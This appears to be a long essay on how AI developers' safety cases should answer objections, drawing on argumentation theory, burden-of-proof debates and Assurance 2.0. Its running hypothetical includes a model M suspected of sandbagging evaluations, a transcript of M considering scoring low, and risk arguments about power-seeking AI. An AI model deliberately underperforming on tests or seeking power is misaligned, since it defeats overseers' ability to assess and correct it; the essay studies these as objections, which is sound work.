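Much of the answer to all three objections is that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, it can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting what it will be. This answers the demand for complete data. It helps less with the gap between model and world, because a cautious model can still be wrong, so the defenders add a monitor that switches to a more conservative policy if events depart from the predictions. For physical processes, they rely on AI tools to help build models faster. But another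 of the six types of objection is that such tools will not arrive in time, so the defenders need to answer that as well.

Answering objections by type saves work, but the example also shows its risk. The three versions share a topic, but the common answer settles only one of them. M's developer could make the same mistake with O1. If critics say that commercial pressure led the evaluators to choose tasks that M does badly on, the developer can ask an outside team to choose the tasks. But that would not answer critics who say that separate tasks cannot show what M could do by combining its skills. For this purpose, two objections belong to the same type only if the same answer would defeat both. An author who quotes critics under each heading, as the defenders did, lets readers check whether the grouping is fair.

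### When an author may refuse to answer

Even a serious objection does not always need a fresh reply. In pragma-dialectics, the theory of argument that van Eemeren developed with Rob Grootendorst, anyone who advances a standpoint must defend it if the other party to the discussion asks. Johnson quotes two exceptions. The author need not defend the standpoint again to the same critic if their starting points have not changed since, and need not answer a critic who refuses to be bound by any rules or starting points.

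Without the exception for repetition, a persistent critic could keep a discussion going forever. Slate Star Codex's *Against Interminable Arguments* (2016) describes disputes that never get beyond people yelling "HORSE!" or "MULE!" at each other. The post endorses the norm that people should defend their beliefs and seek out counterarguments, but warns that a community can come to treat reviving such disputes as a virtue and avoiding them as cowardice.

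The exception is narrower for a document than for a conversation, because new readers may not have seen the earlier answer. The author should at least tell them where to find it. Starting points also change quickly in AI. If the developer answered O4 in 2025 by saying that its sandbox was secure, it could not simply repeat that answer after July 2026. It would also have to reconsider its answer to O2 each time it retrained M.

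The exception for critics who accept no starting points is easier to abuse. The developer owes no further answer to a critic who rejects every test the developer runs, rejects the same tests when an outside team runs them, and will not say what evidence would count. A critic who argues that a sufficiently capable model could fool any test may sound similar, but this critic has given a reason, and the developer can ask whether M is that capable.

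Both exceptions also concern only what an author owes the critic. In a safety case, a third party, the board, has to decide. If an unreasonable critic raises a doubt that the board shares, the developer still owes the board an answer.

A developer may also decline to answer quibbles. Johnson describes nitpicking as pursuing small points as though they were major problems, and worries that an author who responds will get bogged down. The test for strength applies here too. If a critic points out that the red team had eleven members, not twelve, the developer can correct the number without changing anything else. But small errors are sometimes evidence of larger ones. If the safety case reports that M failed all forty tasks and a critic finds that it passed one, the developer may still be able to defend its conclusion, but the board will want to know how the developer miscounted.

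Sometimes a developer can't tell whether an objection is a quibble because the critic has not explained it. Van Laar and Krabbe, who study the rules of argument, hold that critics can have obligations too, depending on how the person they criticise reacts. Van Laar (2014), in *Criticism in Need of Clarification*, adds that it helps a discussion when critics make clear what lies behind their doubts, even if they defend no position of their own. It is fair to ask this of them because, as Macagno's commentary on that work explains, criticising a position presupposes some reason for not accepting it, which the critic can state and defend. So the developer may ask a critic what would follow if the objection were correct, and set the objection aside if no answer comes. When the developer has only foreseen an objection, there is nobody to ask, and it has to work out the most damaging interpretation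 itself.

An author who declines to answer an objection should give the reason, whatever it is, and one sentence can be enough. When the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen attacked a central doctrine of John Searle's theory of language in detail, Searle replied in a footnote that Cohen's conclusion "seems unwarranted". In *Responding To Objections*, Johnson criticizes this reply for giving readers no idea why.

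### The American rule on significant comments

American law imposes a similar duty on federal agencies. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make a regulation must usually publish a proposal and let anyone comment on it. Courts have held that the agency must also respond to significant comments, and the Supreme Court restated this in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). If the agency ignores a significant comment, a court can strike down the regulation or send it back to the agency.

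The courts' idea of significance is close to Govier's first mark. In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), a federal appeals court in Washington explained that a comment is significant if its point, if true, is relevant to the decision and, if accepted, would require a change to the proposed rule. The number of people who agree with it is not part of the test. An agency can group similar comments and answer them together.

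The repeal of the American net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular traffic, shows how this works when an agency receives a very large number of comments. The Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million on its 2017 proposal. The New York attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student who used automated software. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the same appeals court upheld most of the repeal but sent some of it back, partly because the commission had not properly addressed warnings that providers could slow the connections that emergency services rely on. Relatively few commenters had raised this point, but it was relevant and serious, so the commission had to address it despite the millions of form letters it had also received.

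The rule is less demanding than a duty to foresee objections, because it covers only those that somebody has submitted. But its enforcement is stricter than anything M's developer faces, because an independent court can reverse a decision if the agency did not answer one. A company's board can refuse to approve a safety case for the same reason, but nobody compels it to.

### When objections cost almost nothing

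The student who sent millions of comments in 2017 needed only simple software. A language model can now write ten thousand objections to M's safety case, each worded differently and supported by reasons. At one working day per reply, one person would need more than 38 years to answer them separately. Johnson's own principle about impossible duties therefore rules out a duty to respond to everything.

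Some of the grounds for the duty also weaken when objections are automated. Civility is a reason to answer a person, but nobody is offended if an automated objection gets no reply. Volume used to be some evidence that an audience cared about an objection, but it no longer is, because anyone can post the same objection a thousand times. Authors who rely on Govier's second mark therefore have to ask their actual audience whether it cares about the objection. Reasons are also easy to generate, which undermines Johnson's preference for objections that come with them. A request for clarification will not deter a critic who can generate the clarification.

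Logical seriousness still applies, because it depends on an objection's content and not its origin. If M did sandbag, O2 is correct even if a machine raised it among nine thousand worthless complaints. The developer therefore can't use an objection's origin as a reason to discard it, and the study by Viger and colleagues suggests that doing so would lose useful objections.

Reading an objection takes much less time than answering it. At five minutes each, ten thousand objections would take about 833 hours to read, or roughly a month for five people. Many would probably be repetitions, which software could group first. But a rare objection could end up in a large group that it only superficially resembles, as the warning about emergency services could have. So the developer should have people read a random sample from each group and every objection that fits into none. A duty to look at every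 objection and answer every serious type is still feasible at this volume, though it may not be if critics can send ten million.

### Ranking the objections to M

The ranking of O1 to O4 under Govier's and Johnson's rules depends partly on the audience. Assume that M's board meets in October 2026. Every member has read about Hugging Face, one is worried about sandbagging, a few have asked about future tools, and none knows how red teams design proxy tasks. The ratings below are rough judgements.

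| Objection | Serious if it held? (Govier) | Does the board take it seriously? (Govier) | Strength (Johnson) | Proximity (Johnson) | Salience (Johnson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1: tasks do not match real attacks | Yes | No | High | High | Medium |
| O2: M underperformed on purpose | Yes | Yes | High | High | High |
| O3: later tools will raise M's ability | Yes | Somewhat | Medium | Medium | Medium |
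| O4: test environment was not isolated | Only if it affected the scores | Yes | Uncertain | Low | High |

O2 comes first under both rules, but the order of the rest differs. Under Govier's rule, O3 and O4 are roughly level and O1 is last, because the board has not thought of it. Under Johnson's, O1 is a close second, followed by O3 and then O4. Johnson does not say how to combine his weights, so an author who cared mostly about salience could move O4 above O3.

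The disagreement about O1 comes entirely from what the board does not know. If several security researchers joined the board, they would immediately ask about the proxy tasks, and O1 would rise to the top of Govier's list even though the evidence about M had not changed. Here the developer should follow Johnson and explain O1 to the board before answering it.

Govier's rule handles O4 better than a rule that ranks objections only by their power to undermine the argument, under which an author could leave out a leak that did not affect the scores. A board that has read about Hugging Face will still ask whether M damaged anyone else's systems. The developer has to answer because the board asked, and it should disconnect the machines before writing the reply.

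## Who bears the burden of proof in safety cases and in risk arguments

Suppose M's developer tells the board that nobody has shown M to be dangerous, and a critic replies that nobody has shown M to be safe. Both could be right. Whether the board should allow M's release then depends on which of them has the burden of proof, that is, which of them must give reasons until it has given enough. The developer can release M if the critic has the burden, but must keep M in the laboratory if the burden is its own.

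The answer also affects where the regress can end. If the burden can pass from the author to the critic at some point, the author may stop answering objections then, at least until the critic offers something that deserves a reply.

### Whately and the comparison with courts

Modern theories of the burden of proof owe much to Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop of Dublin who wrote the textbook *Elements of Rhetoric*. Godden (2022), in *On the Normativity of Presumptions*, quotes his view that a presumption stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it, and that the burden of proof lies with whoever disputes it. Whately often compared argument with the law, which presumes the accused innocent and makes the prosecution prove guilt. He also saw a presumption in favour of existing institutions. He thought that change is not good in itself, so anyone who demands it should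 give a reason.

Whately's rule does not settle the dispute about M, because each side can say that the other wants the change. The developer can point out that companies have always been free to publish most software until someone shows that it does harm. The critic can reply that nobody outside the company has M yet, and that releasing it would change the situation for everyone else.

Fred Kauffeld, an American scholar of rhetoric, thought the comparison with courts had misled people. In *Presumptions and the Distribution of Argumentative Burdens in Acts of Proposing and Accusing* (1997), he joined others in warning against applying legal presumptions too hastily to decisions about future action. As Godden explains, court rules about burdens turn principles of fairness into a fixed procedure, and Whately assumed much the same principles govern ordinary deliberation. Kauffeld did not think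 these principles explain how people come to have burdens outside a court.

### Proposing and advising

Kauffeld's own explanation starts from speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as promising, accusing, proposing or advising. According to *Dancing, Dueling, And Argumentation* (2010), he thinks that people take on obligations in argument through what they do, and not because of what kind of beings they are or because argument has its own inner morality. Kauffeld (2007), in *Two views of the Necessity to Manifest Rationality in Argumentation*, borrows an account of obligation from the philosopher Geoffrey Warnock. A person has an obligation to act if:

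- others will foreseeably suffer harm if the person does not act;
- they are counting on the person to prevent or repair that harm; and
- the person would otherwise have spoken or acted falsely.

A promise meets all three conditions. So, in Kauffeld's view, does a proposal, which works as follows:

1. The proposer wants people to consider something they might otherwise think not worth their time.
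2. The proposer openly undertakes to give reasons for it and to answer their doubts.
3. If the answers are poor, people can blame the proposer for wasting their time.
4. A sensible person would not risk this blame without preparing, so the audience can presume that the proposer has thought the matter through.
5. The audience therefore has a reason to listen.

The main example in Kauffeld's *The Good Case For Practical Propositions* (1998) is the *Federalist Papers*, 85 letters that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under the name Publius to win support for the American Constitution. In the first letter, Hamilton promised a satisfactory answer to every objection that seemed to deserve his readers' attention.

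Step 4 is a weak point when the proposer is an AI developer. It gives the board a reason to trust the developer only if the developer expects to suffer for a careless or dishonest safety case. A developer that left out the transcript in which M considers scoring low would risk very little if it was confident that nobody would find the transcript. The board could make the presumption more reasonable by letting outside reviewers read the transcripts and by punishing omissions.

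Kauffeld (1999), in *Dialectical tier argumentation as structured by proposing and advising*, calls the burdens of proposers and advisers "strikingly different" and concludes that their duties to answer objections differ too. He uses the example of George Washington's Farewell Address of 1796, in which the president advised Americans to avoid permanent foreign alliances. The example suggests that the duties differ partly because an adviser offers a judgement to people who will make up their own minds, and may rely in part on experience they lack. Washington could reasonably give his advice without staying to answer objections. If he had asked Congress to outlaw such alliances, its members could have expected him to answer their objections first.

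Kauffeld's rule for proposers is that they must answer an objection if someone has raised it and it is worth considering in the circumstances. A proposer who dismisses an objection has to show why it is not worth considering. He finds several grounds for dismissal in the *Federalist Papers*:

- nobody can foresee the danger in the time available for the decision;
- nobody can substantiate the objection;
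- it describes something that is possible in theory but contrary to fact;
- it conflicts with common sense;
- safeguards make the danger very unlikely.

These grounds are riskier to rely on for M than for the Constitution. Many of the dangers Publius set aside would arise only if a future Congress passed bad laws, and a later Congress could repeal those laws. M's developer might likewise set O3 aside on the ground that nobody can predict which tools people will build next year, but if it publishes M's weights, it can't undo the release when such a tool appears. A developer that relies on the ground about safeguards is answering the objection, which requires evidence, so the board should ask for tests of the safeguards.

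Kauffeld's account of why people listen to proposers supports a duty to answer the objections a developer foresees, even though the rule seems to excuse it from answering those nobody has raised. If the board may presume that the developer has thought the matter through, a developer that knows about sandbagging and waits to see whether anyone mentions it is taking advantage of that presumption. The account also supports at least some duty to look for objections the developer doesn't yet know about.

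### When the burden moves to the critic

According to Kauffeld, a proposer has an "Apparently Good Case" after giving a cogent argument and cogent replies to every objection that has been raised and seems worth considering. The case is only "apparently" good because someone may later find a telling objection. It is Kauffeld's version of a prima facie case, one strong enough that the other side must now give reasons against it. The proposer can then say that they have discharged their burden of proof and that the audience ought to consider the arguments carefully. Anyone who wants to prolong the debate must accept a burden of proof to justify the time it will take. Kauffeld says Publius ended the *Federalist Papers* on these terms.

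The exchange about O2 shows how this would stop the regress. The critic had last suggested that fine-tuning might not work on a model that learned to underperform by itself. If the burden has moved, the critic has to show that this possibility justifies another two months of experiments, rather than just mention it. The critic could cite a smaller model that taught itself to underperform and kept doing so after fine-tuning. That result would return the burden to the developer. The exchange could continue in this way, but it ends when critics have no objections left that justify a delay. A fixed limit of two rounds would end it even if the critic had just found the smaller model.

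In van Eemeren and Grootendorst's pragma-dialectics, any such stopping point is a concession to lack of time, because the ideal discussion continues until one side is convinced. Kauffeld suggests a different ideal for deliberation, which he takes from Pericles, who boasted that his fellow Athenians debated their plans carefully and then acted boldly. People who deliberate want to act well, and they can't do that if they never finish. A problem may get worse while they talk, and a group that talks without deciding may lose confidence in its ability to decide.

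The ideal favours the developer less than it may seem to. A board that refuses to release M has also made a decision. Kauffeld admits that an Apparently Good Case may not be persuasive enough to justify ending the debate, and that people should then often continue it.

### Johnson's dilemma

Johnson (1999), in *Commentary on Kauffeld*, agreed that a prima facie case would settle who has the burden of proof, but asked how moving the burden would prevent the regress. He also wanted to know what a prima facie case is. Writers on rhetoric had defined it as a case that stands on its own and demands rebuttal, or as one that is complete and consistent. Kauffeld himself thought both definitions probably circular. Johnson considered weakening Govier's requirements for a Good Case, or asking only that the premises be relevant, sufficient and acceptable to some minimal degree. He doubted that either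 would help, because of a dilemma:

- If a prima facie case includes replies to objections, its author must know which objections to answer and whether the replies need replies of their own. The prima facie case was supposed to solve those problems.
- If it includes no replies, it is hard to see how it could even appear adequate while it ignores every known objection.

M's safety case shows why a developer has to include some replies to objections. A board that had heard of sandbagging would not think the developer's four-step argument was adequate if it left sandbagging out.

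That need not restart the regress. Suppose a prima facie case must answer the serious objections its author knows of or would find by a reasonable search, including any to the author's own replies. The author then owes nothing further until a critic raises a new objection and gives reasons for it. The task is finite because anyone could know of or reasonably find only so many objections by a given date. Johnson is still right that the idea of a prima facie case does not identify which objections are serious. An author needs a separate account of significance for that, such as Govier's.

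Johnson noticed a related tension in Kauffeld's view. Kauffeld wants criteria that are principled and not ad hoc, but he also wants them to vary with the circumstances. These aims are compatible if people settle the criteria for a type of decision before anyone presents a case. One way is to use "stock issues", an idea that Johnson traces to Whately and equates with Govier's most salient objections.

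In American academic debate, anyone who proposes a new policy has to show that there is a serious problem, that present arrangements cause it, that the proposal would solve it, and that the proposal's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. These points are called the stock issues. Jacobs, in *Recovery and Reconstruction of Principles of Academic Debate as Dialectical Model*, lists making a prima facie case among six obligations that debate theory places on reasonable arguers. Traditionally, the side that proposes the policy must cover all the stock issues in its opening speech, and it can lose for omitting one even if its opponents say nothing useful.

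The eight defeaters in the template by Goemans and colleagues could serve as stock issues for safety cases like M's. The developer would know in advance what to cover, and could not leave out O2 just because O3 was easier to answer. But the list omits O4 and sets no standard for the answers. The developer could meet the requirement with a paragraph on sandbagging, even though the exchange about O2 began because critics thought the first answer was inadequate.

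Stock issues are therefore a good reply to one part of Johnson's dilemma. An author can use them to decide where to begin, but not to judge when an answer is good enough. M's developer should address the published list and any other serious objection it finds. Someone other than the developers should maintain the list, because each developer would benefit from shortening it.

### The developer as proposer

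When M's developer presents its safety case, it is proposing a release, so on Kauffeld's account it has the burden of proof. Kauffeld usually bases this burden on the proposer's request for people's time and attention. M's developer is asking for much more, since a release would expose hospitals, banks and their customers to whatever M can do. Warnock's conditions fit well, because people may suffer foreseeable harm, the board is counting on the developer to prevent it, and the developer has told the board that M is safe enough.

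In Kauffeld's account, a proposer undertakes to answer the audience's doubts, but the developer makes its proposal to its board, and most of the people at risk, such as the hospital's patients, are not in that audience. If the burden depended only on what the developer had promised its board, a private company with an undemanding board would owe very little. The obligation to the patients needs a different basis, such as the ordinary duty not to endanger other people without good reason. The board can partly make up for the patients' absence by asking the questions they would ask.

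A developer might also try to move the burden to critics too soon. Suppose it answers O1 to O4 well and says that anyone who wants a delay must now show that M is dangerous. This is fair to critics who can test M, but the others have no way to meet the burden, so giving it to them decides the question in the developer's favour. The developer should let competent critics examine M, or at least its test records, before it demands proof from them.

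### Warnings, advice and bans

People who make risk arguments do several different things, and Kauffeld's account implies that the answers they owe depend on which they are doing. The table applies his account to four of these. Kauffeld did not write about AI.

| What the author does | What the author asks of the audience | What the author should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Warns of a danger | Attention | Doubts about whether the danger is real enough to investigate |
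| Advises someone who will decide | Serious consideration | Doubts about the author's knowledge and whether the advice suits the person's situation |
| Proposes an investigation | Time and money | The above, and whether the investigation could find anything useful |
| Proposes a ban | Obedience, with penalties | The above, and the costs of the ban, the alternatives and whether it would work |

Some researchers urged the American government to quickly investigate what was going on in AI. A critic could reasonably ask them what the government should look for. It would be unreasonable to demand proof that AI will escape human control, because the investigation would be meant to find out whether something like that is likely.

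Authors can abuse these distinctions by defending a call for a ban as if it were only a warning. Someone might call for a worldwide halt to AI development and, when critics ask about lost medical research, reply that they only wanted to draw attention to a danger. Companies can do the reverse and treat every warning as a demand for a ban, then dismiss it for ignoring a ban's drawbacks. In both cases, it helps to ask what the author wants the audience to do.

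*Dialectical Obligations in Political Debate* points out that there may be good arguments both for and against a proposal for action. There is generally no objective way to add up advantages and disadvantages of different kinds, so each member of the audience has to weigh them. An author who proposes a ban should therefore admit that some medical research would be lost, estimate the loss, and explain why the ban is still worthwhile. The author doesn't have to show that there would be no loss.

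### Precaution and the costs of restriction

Both sides can also claim that the presumption should favour them. Those who favour precaution give three main reasons. First, the worst harms from AI might be irreversible, whereas a society that holds a model back can still release it later. Second, the developer chose to create the risk, but most of the people who bear it had no say. Third, the developer knows far more about M than anyone else, so it can prove that M is safe more easily than outsiders can prove that it is unsafe.

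Opponents of restriction reply that delay can also do irreversible harm. If M could help find a treatment for a disease, some patients will die waiting for it. They add that governments should have to justify coercion, and that a restriction can outlast the reasons for it because officials and established companies benefit from it. If one country stops, a less careful rival may also carry on.

American law has sometimes put the burden of proof on the company and sometimes on the regulator. Since 1938, a drug company has had to show that a new drug is safe before selling it. But under a 1976 law on toxic chemicals, the Environmental Protection Agency had to justify any ban on a chemical already in use. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on asbestos, which was known to cause cancer, and in 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban because the agency had not justified it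 well enough. Much weaker evidence of harm could have kept a new drug off the market.

The presumption chosen can settle the practical question, so its supporters need to defend that effect. Godden argues that the need to end a discussion does not justify putting the burden on one side rather than the other, because that choice favours a particular outcome.

The case for precaution seems stronger for the release of a particular model, because the developer has the evidence and proposes the action, and a delay of a few months usually does less harm than a serious cyberattack. The arguments are more evenly balanced for a permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI. Its proponents would coerce others and stop useful systems along with dangerous ones, but if they are right about the danger, waiting for better evidence could be fatal.

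### Three risk arguments and their critics

*The Dialectical Tier Revisited* lists three ways an author can mishandle objections: describing them unfairly, answering them badly, or leaving out one that mattered. Each risk argument below requires more of its readers than the last, so its authors can expect less forgiving critics.

**A philosophical puzzle.** Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, which has the subtitle *A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that safety measures may make AI more dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to help her climb. The chalk will not save her, and she will fall from higher up if she has it, so it would be wrong to give it to her. The argument about AI has the same structure:

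1. A safety failure will certainly occur. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.
5. Therefore, we should not provide safety measures.

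The paper answers three foreseeable kinds of objection in its main text. Optimists deny premise 1 because they expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Mitigators accept that failures will happen but want to limit the damage. Holists accept that the first failure will be worse, but say we should consider everything that happens, not only that failure.

Cappelen and colleagues make three arguments against the optimists. First, safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, which they call bottlenecks. Second, near-perfect safety gets harder and harder to achieve, just as a smaller target is harder to hit with a dart, whereas a powerful system can do damage without precision. Third, even if safety and danger stay roughly level, random fluctuations will sometimes put danger ahead. Cappelen and colleagues use the same arguments against mitigation, but concede that some measures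 both prevent and soften failures. Handles on a cliff, for example, would help a climber avoid falling and also slow her fall.

Cappelen and colleagues' replies to holism are weaker. One kind of holist thinks that people will learn more from a serious first failure and so prevent later ones. They say that this holist accepts their analysis of a single climb, so "the burden is on them" to explain why several climbs are different. But the holist has already explained that people learn from one climb to the next. Cappelen and colleagues first answer that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for every climb, which assumes that the climbs don't affect each other. They also argue that people would learn too slowly to keep up with AI, and this is the answer that needed the evidence. They admit in a footnote that they have no knock-down argument against the most optimistic version.

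Another holist objection uses an example of a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. We can save only the village. If we do, the first attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but the total number of deaths will fall from 432,000 to 430,000. So a worse first disaster can be part of a better outcome, which contradicts premise 2. (The paper says that holists challenge premise 3, but the example leaves that premise alone.)

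Cappelen and colleagues reply that we can't be certain of the later AI disasters, since the destruction of the village might lead the town to increase its safety measures and so survive. This reply is hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper. It assumes that people can learn quickly from a disaster and that safety measures then help them, but Cappelen and colleagues elsewhere doubt that learning can keep up and argue that safety measures make things worse. They acknowledge that the effect of safety measures in such cases is complicated. Reviewers should therefore read an author's replies together, since each may look reasonable on its own.

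The authors list further replies that they have not answered. Perhaps nobody can build very powerful AI, or people will choose not to, or nobody can assign sensible probabilities to such events. Listing these replies without answering them is appropriate because the authors present the argument as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to an implausible conclusion, and invite others to find the mistake. A lobbyist who cited the paper against a safety law would be making a proposal, and would have to answer all of these replies.

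**A probability estimate.** Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is closer to advice. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was deciding how much to spend on AI risk. He gave a probability for each of six premises, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

1. By 2070, people will be able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically and have advanced abilities (65 per cent).
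2. They will have strong incentives to do so (80 per cent).
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do, but are still attractive to use (40 per cent).
4. Some systems will seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 per cent).
5. This will grow until humanity has permanently lost nearly all its power (40 per cent).
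6. That will be an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

Multiplying the six probabilities (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95) gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

He answered most objections next to the premise they challenged. For example, he considered whether people could manage with simpler tools that don't plan, and whether early accidents would prompt them to correct the problem. When an objection had some force but did not refute a premise, he could lower the premise's probability, which Dung's basic theory does not allow.

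Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to comment on a draft, and their own estimates ranged from far below 1 per cent to more than 75 per cent. Nate Soares thought Carlsmith's figure much too low. He objected that dividing an argument into many uncertain steps tends to produce a small number, because people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability. David Thorstad, a philosopher whose estimate was among the lowest, later complained that the report gave too little argument that AI systems would seek power on such a scale. Carlsmith could answer Thorstad by supplying the missing argument, but adding a paragraph under premise 4 would not answer Soares, whose objection applies to the whole method. By publishing the reviews, Carlsmith at least let readers see objections that his report had not settled.

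Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares make the most demanding proposal. In their 2025 book, they argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like current methods, and they call for an international treaty to stop its development, backed by force if necessary. On Kauffeld's account, they have to defend both the prediction and the treaty.

The book is short, and an online supplement, arranged by chapter, answers many more objections. This works well for a long list of objections, because readers can look up the ones that worry them. It works less well for an objection to a central step, since many people will read only the book and judge the proposal by it.

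Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, made such an objection in her review, complaining that the book's story relies on a sudden leap in AI's abilities that it does little to justify. If progress is gradual, people may have time to study weaker systems and correct their mistakes. Defenders of the book replied that its argument does not need a sudden leap, because methods that work on weaker systems could still fail the first time a system is strong enough to take over. That is a serious reply, but it needs its own support, since researchers might learn enough from slightly weaker systems to get the first dangerous one right. Readers deciding whether to support a treaty enforced by military action can fairly expect the book itself to include that discussion.

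## How a safety case closes an objection

Clara Collier thinks her objection to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* stands, the book's defenders think they have answered it, and nobody has the job of deciding. Safety engineers try to avoid this situation by recording an objection as a defeater of a particular claim, investigating it, and writing down the outcome. The safety case is not finished until every recorded defeater has an outcome.

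The most detailed version of this procedure is part of Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases that Bloomfield and Rushby introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). The method is meant to produce what they call indefeasible confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that people have such confidence in a claim if they are confident that it is true and that they have not overlooked or left unresolved any doubt that could change their minds.

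### From doubt to outcome

A safety case in Assurance 2.0 is a diagram of boxes. Some boxes contain claims, some contain the reasoning that connects them, and the lowest ones contain evidence. Anyone reviewing the case can attach a defeater to any box. It may start as something vague, such as "I think there's something missing here", which Bloomfield and colleagues call a doubt. An investigator then either dismisses the doubt as unwarranted or turns it into a specific claim, and builds a small argument for or against that claim. The investigation can end in three ways:

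- **Refuted.** The defeater is false, and the original argument stands.
- **Addressed.** The defeater is true, so the authors change the argument, or the system itself, until the defeater no longer applies.
- **Accepted.** The authors leave the flaw in place and explain in writing why the remaining risk is tolerable, given how likely and how serious the harm is. The defeater becomes a residual doubt.

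The authors can keep refuted and addressed defeaters in the diagram as commentary, which saves work when a later reviewer has the same doubt.

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an electrician who has installed a new light and wants to show that it works:

1. The electrician argues that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order, and that nothing else matters.
2. A reviewer attaches a defeater to the claim that nothing else matters. Each part may work now but fail soon.
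3. The electrician shows that the bulb is an LED, which will last for years. This answers the worry about the bulb, but nobody has looked into how long the switch and the wiring will last.
4. The defeater is therefore still unresolved, and so is the claim that the light works.
5. The electrician accepts that the reviewer has a point, adds a new part to the argument about future failures, and marks the defeater as addressed.

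Each claim in the diagram is true, false or unsupported. If a defeater is true or has not been fully investigated, the claim it challenges becomes unsupported, as does every claim that depends on that one, including the top-level conclusion. A false defeater has no effect on the claim. The challenged claim becomes unsupported rather than false because a flaw in the argument for safety does not show that the system is dangerous.

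In Dung's framework, a bare "why?" is not an attack, but in Assurance 2.0 even a vague doubt can delay the whole safety case. This helps a board member who feels uneasy about M's scores but can't yet say why, and it also helps a critic who wants to cause delay. The criteria in *Defeater Cards* would limit such abuse, because a documented defeater must specify its reasons, the part of the system it applies to, and the conditions under which it applies. The paper cites Rushby's argument that nobody can falsify a challenge that has no defined scope. If a critic can't supply these details when asked, the developer can fairly dismiss the doubt.

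### The completeness rule and residual doubts

Barrett and colleagues, who applied Assurance 2.0 to AI in 2025, say that a safety case is incomplete and its main claim is unsupported until its authors have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. A defeater that they have addressed no longer applies, so it does not block completion. Bloomfield and colleagues call a case "open" while any defeater is active and "closed" when no defeater is active and the argument has no other missing parts.

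Like Govier's Exhaustive Case, the rule covers every objection on record, however minor. This is much less work than it sounds, because authors can dismiss a weak objection in a sentence. Deciding which objections are significant becomes part of the investigation, and authors must record that decision where a reviewer can dispute it.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide residual doubts into three categories. Some concern reasoning steps that strongly suggest their conclusion but don't guarantee it. Some concern evidence, such as a small weakness that affects many tests at once. The rest concern steps that are logically valid but rely on something that may not hold where people will use the system. Barrett and colleagues tentatively add a fourth category for outside events the developer can't control. O3 (that later tools will raise M's ability) belongs there, because the developer doesn't control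 what other people build.

Accepting a doubt requires someone to assess the risk it leaves behind, and Barrett and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 includes no method for doing so. They ran into this problem in one of their own examples. Nobody can test whether an AI system could carry out a kind of cyberattack that nobody has thought of, so the safety case relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of attack after release. But the monitoring may be too slow. To accept that doubt, experts would have to estimate how likely an unimagined attack is and how much damage it would do before anyone noticed. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing instead that the system's surroundings are resilient enough to cope. This is sensible, but reviewers can attach defeaters to that new claim too.

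### Counting the doubts that are gone

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed a method that consists almost entirely of closing objections. They named it eliminative argumentation, after Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal that scientists could establish a theory by refuting every reason it might be false. People using the method start from the claim that the system is unsafe, list every reason why it might be, and refute the reasons one at a time. They have to refute them all, because any one would be enough to make the system unsafe. Goodenough and Weinstock returned to the method with two other engineers in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (2023), and Bloomfield and colleagues cite reports that engineers have applied it successfully to real systems.

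Eliminative argumentation has an explicit way to end a chain of replies. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists "argument terminators" among the method's five components, along with claims, evidence, inference rules and defeaters. An author may mark an inference rule "Is OK" only if it is a tautology, so that the conclusion must be true if the premise is. The inference from "M failed all forty tasks" to "M failed the twelfth task" would qualify. The board is worried about the inference from M's scores to what M could do in a real attack, which can never be a tautology.

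Goodenough and his colleagues also proposed expressing confidence as a count, which they call a Baconian probability. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes the notation as the number of resolved defeaters, a vertical bar, and the total number of defeaters. If M's developer has resolved O1, O3 and O4 but not O2, the count is 3|4.

The count shows how much of the known work is done. It does not mean that M is 75 per cent likely to be safe, and it can mislead in several ways:

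- The count is 3|4 whichever objection is left, although an open question about sandbagging is much worse than an open question about a label on a chart.
- The developer could split O1 into forty objections, one for each proxy task, and resolve them all. The count would rise from 3|4 to 42|43 without any new evidence about M.
- If the developer has resolved all four objections and a further search turns up a fifth, the count falls from 4|4 to 4|5, although the developer now knows more about M than before.

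A count of resolved defeaters is more useful if someone else fixes the list in advance. A regulator could compare two safety cases by how many of the template's eight defeaters each had resolved, though it would still have to check the quality of the answers. Many engineers distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases, in which 13 had negative views of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports that Bloomfield and Rushby also think no single measurement can capture confidence.

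The count also relies on each resolved doubt making the conclusion more credible. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether it does. Resolving a doubt might raise confidence, or only restore the confidence people had before they heard of the doubt.

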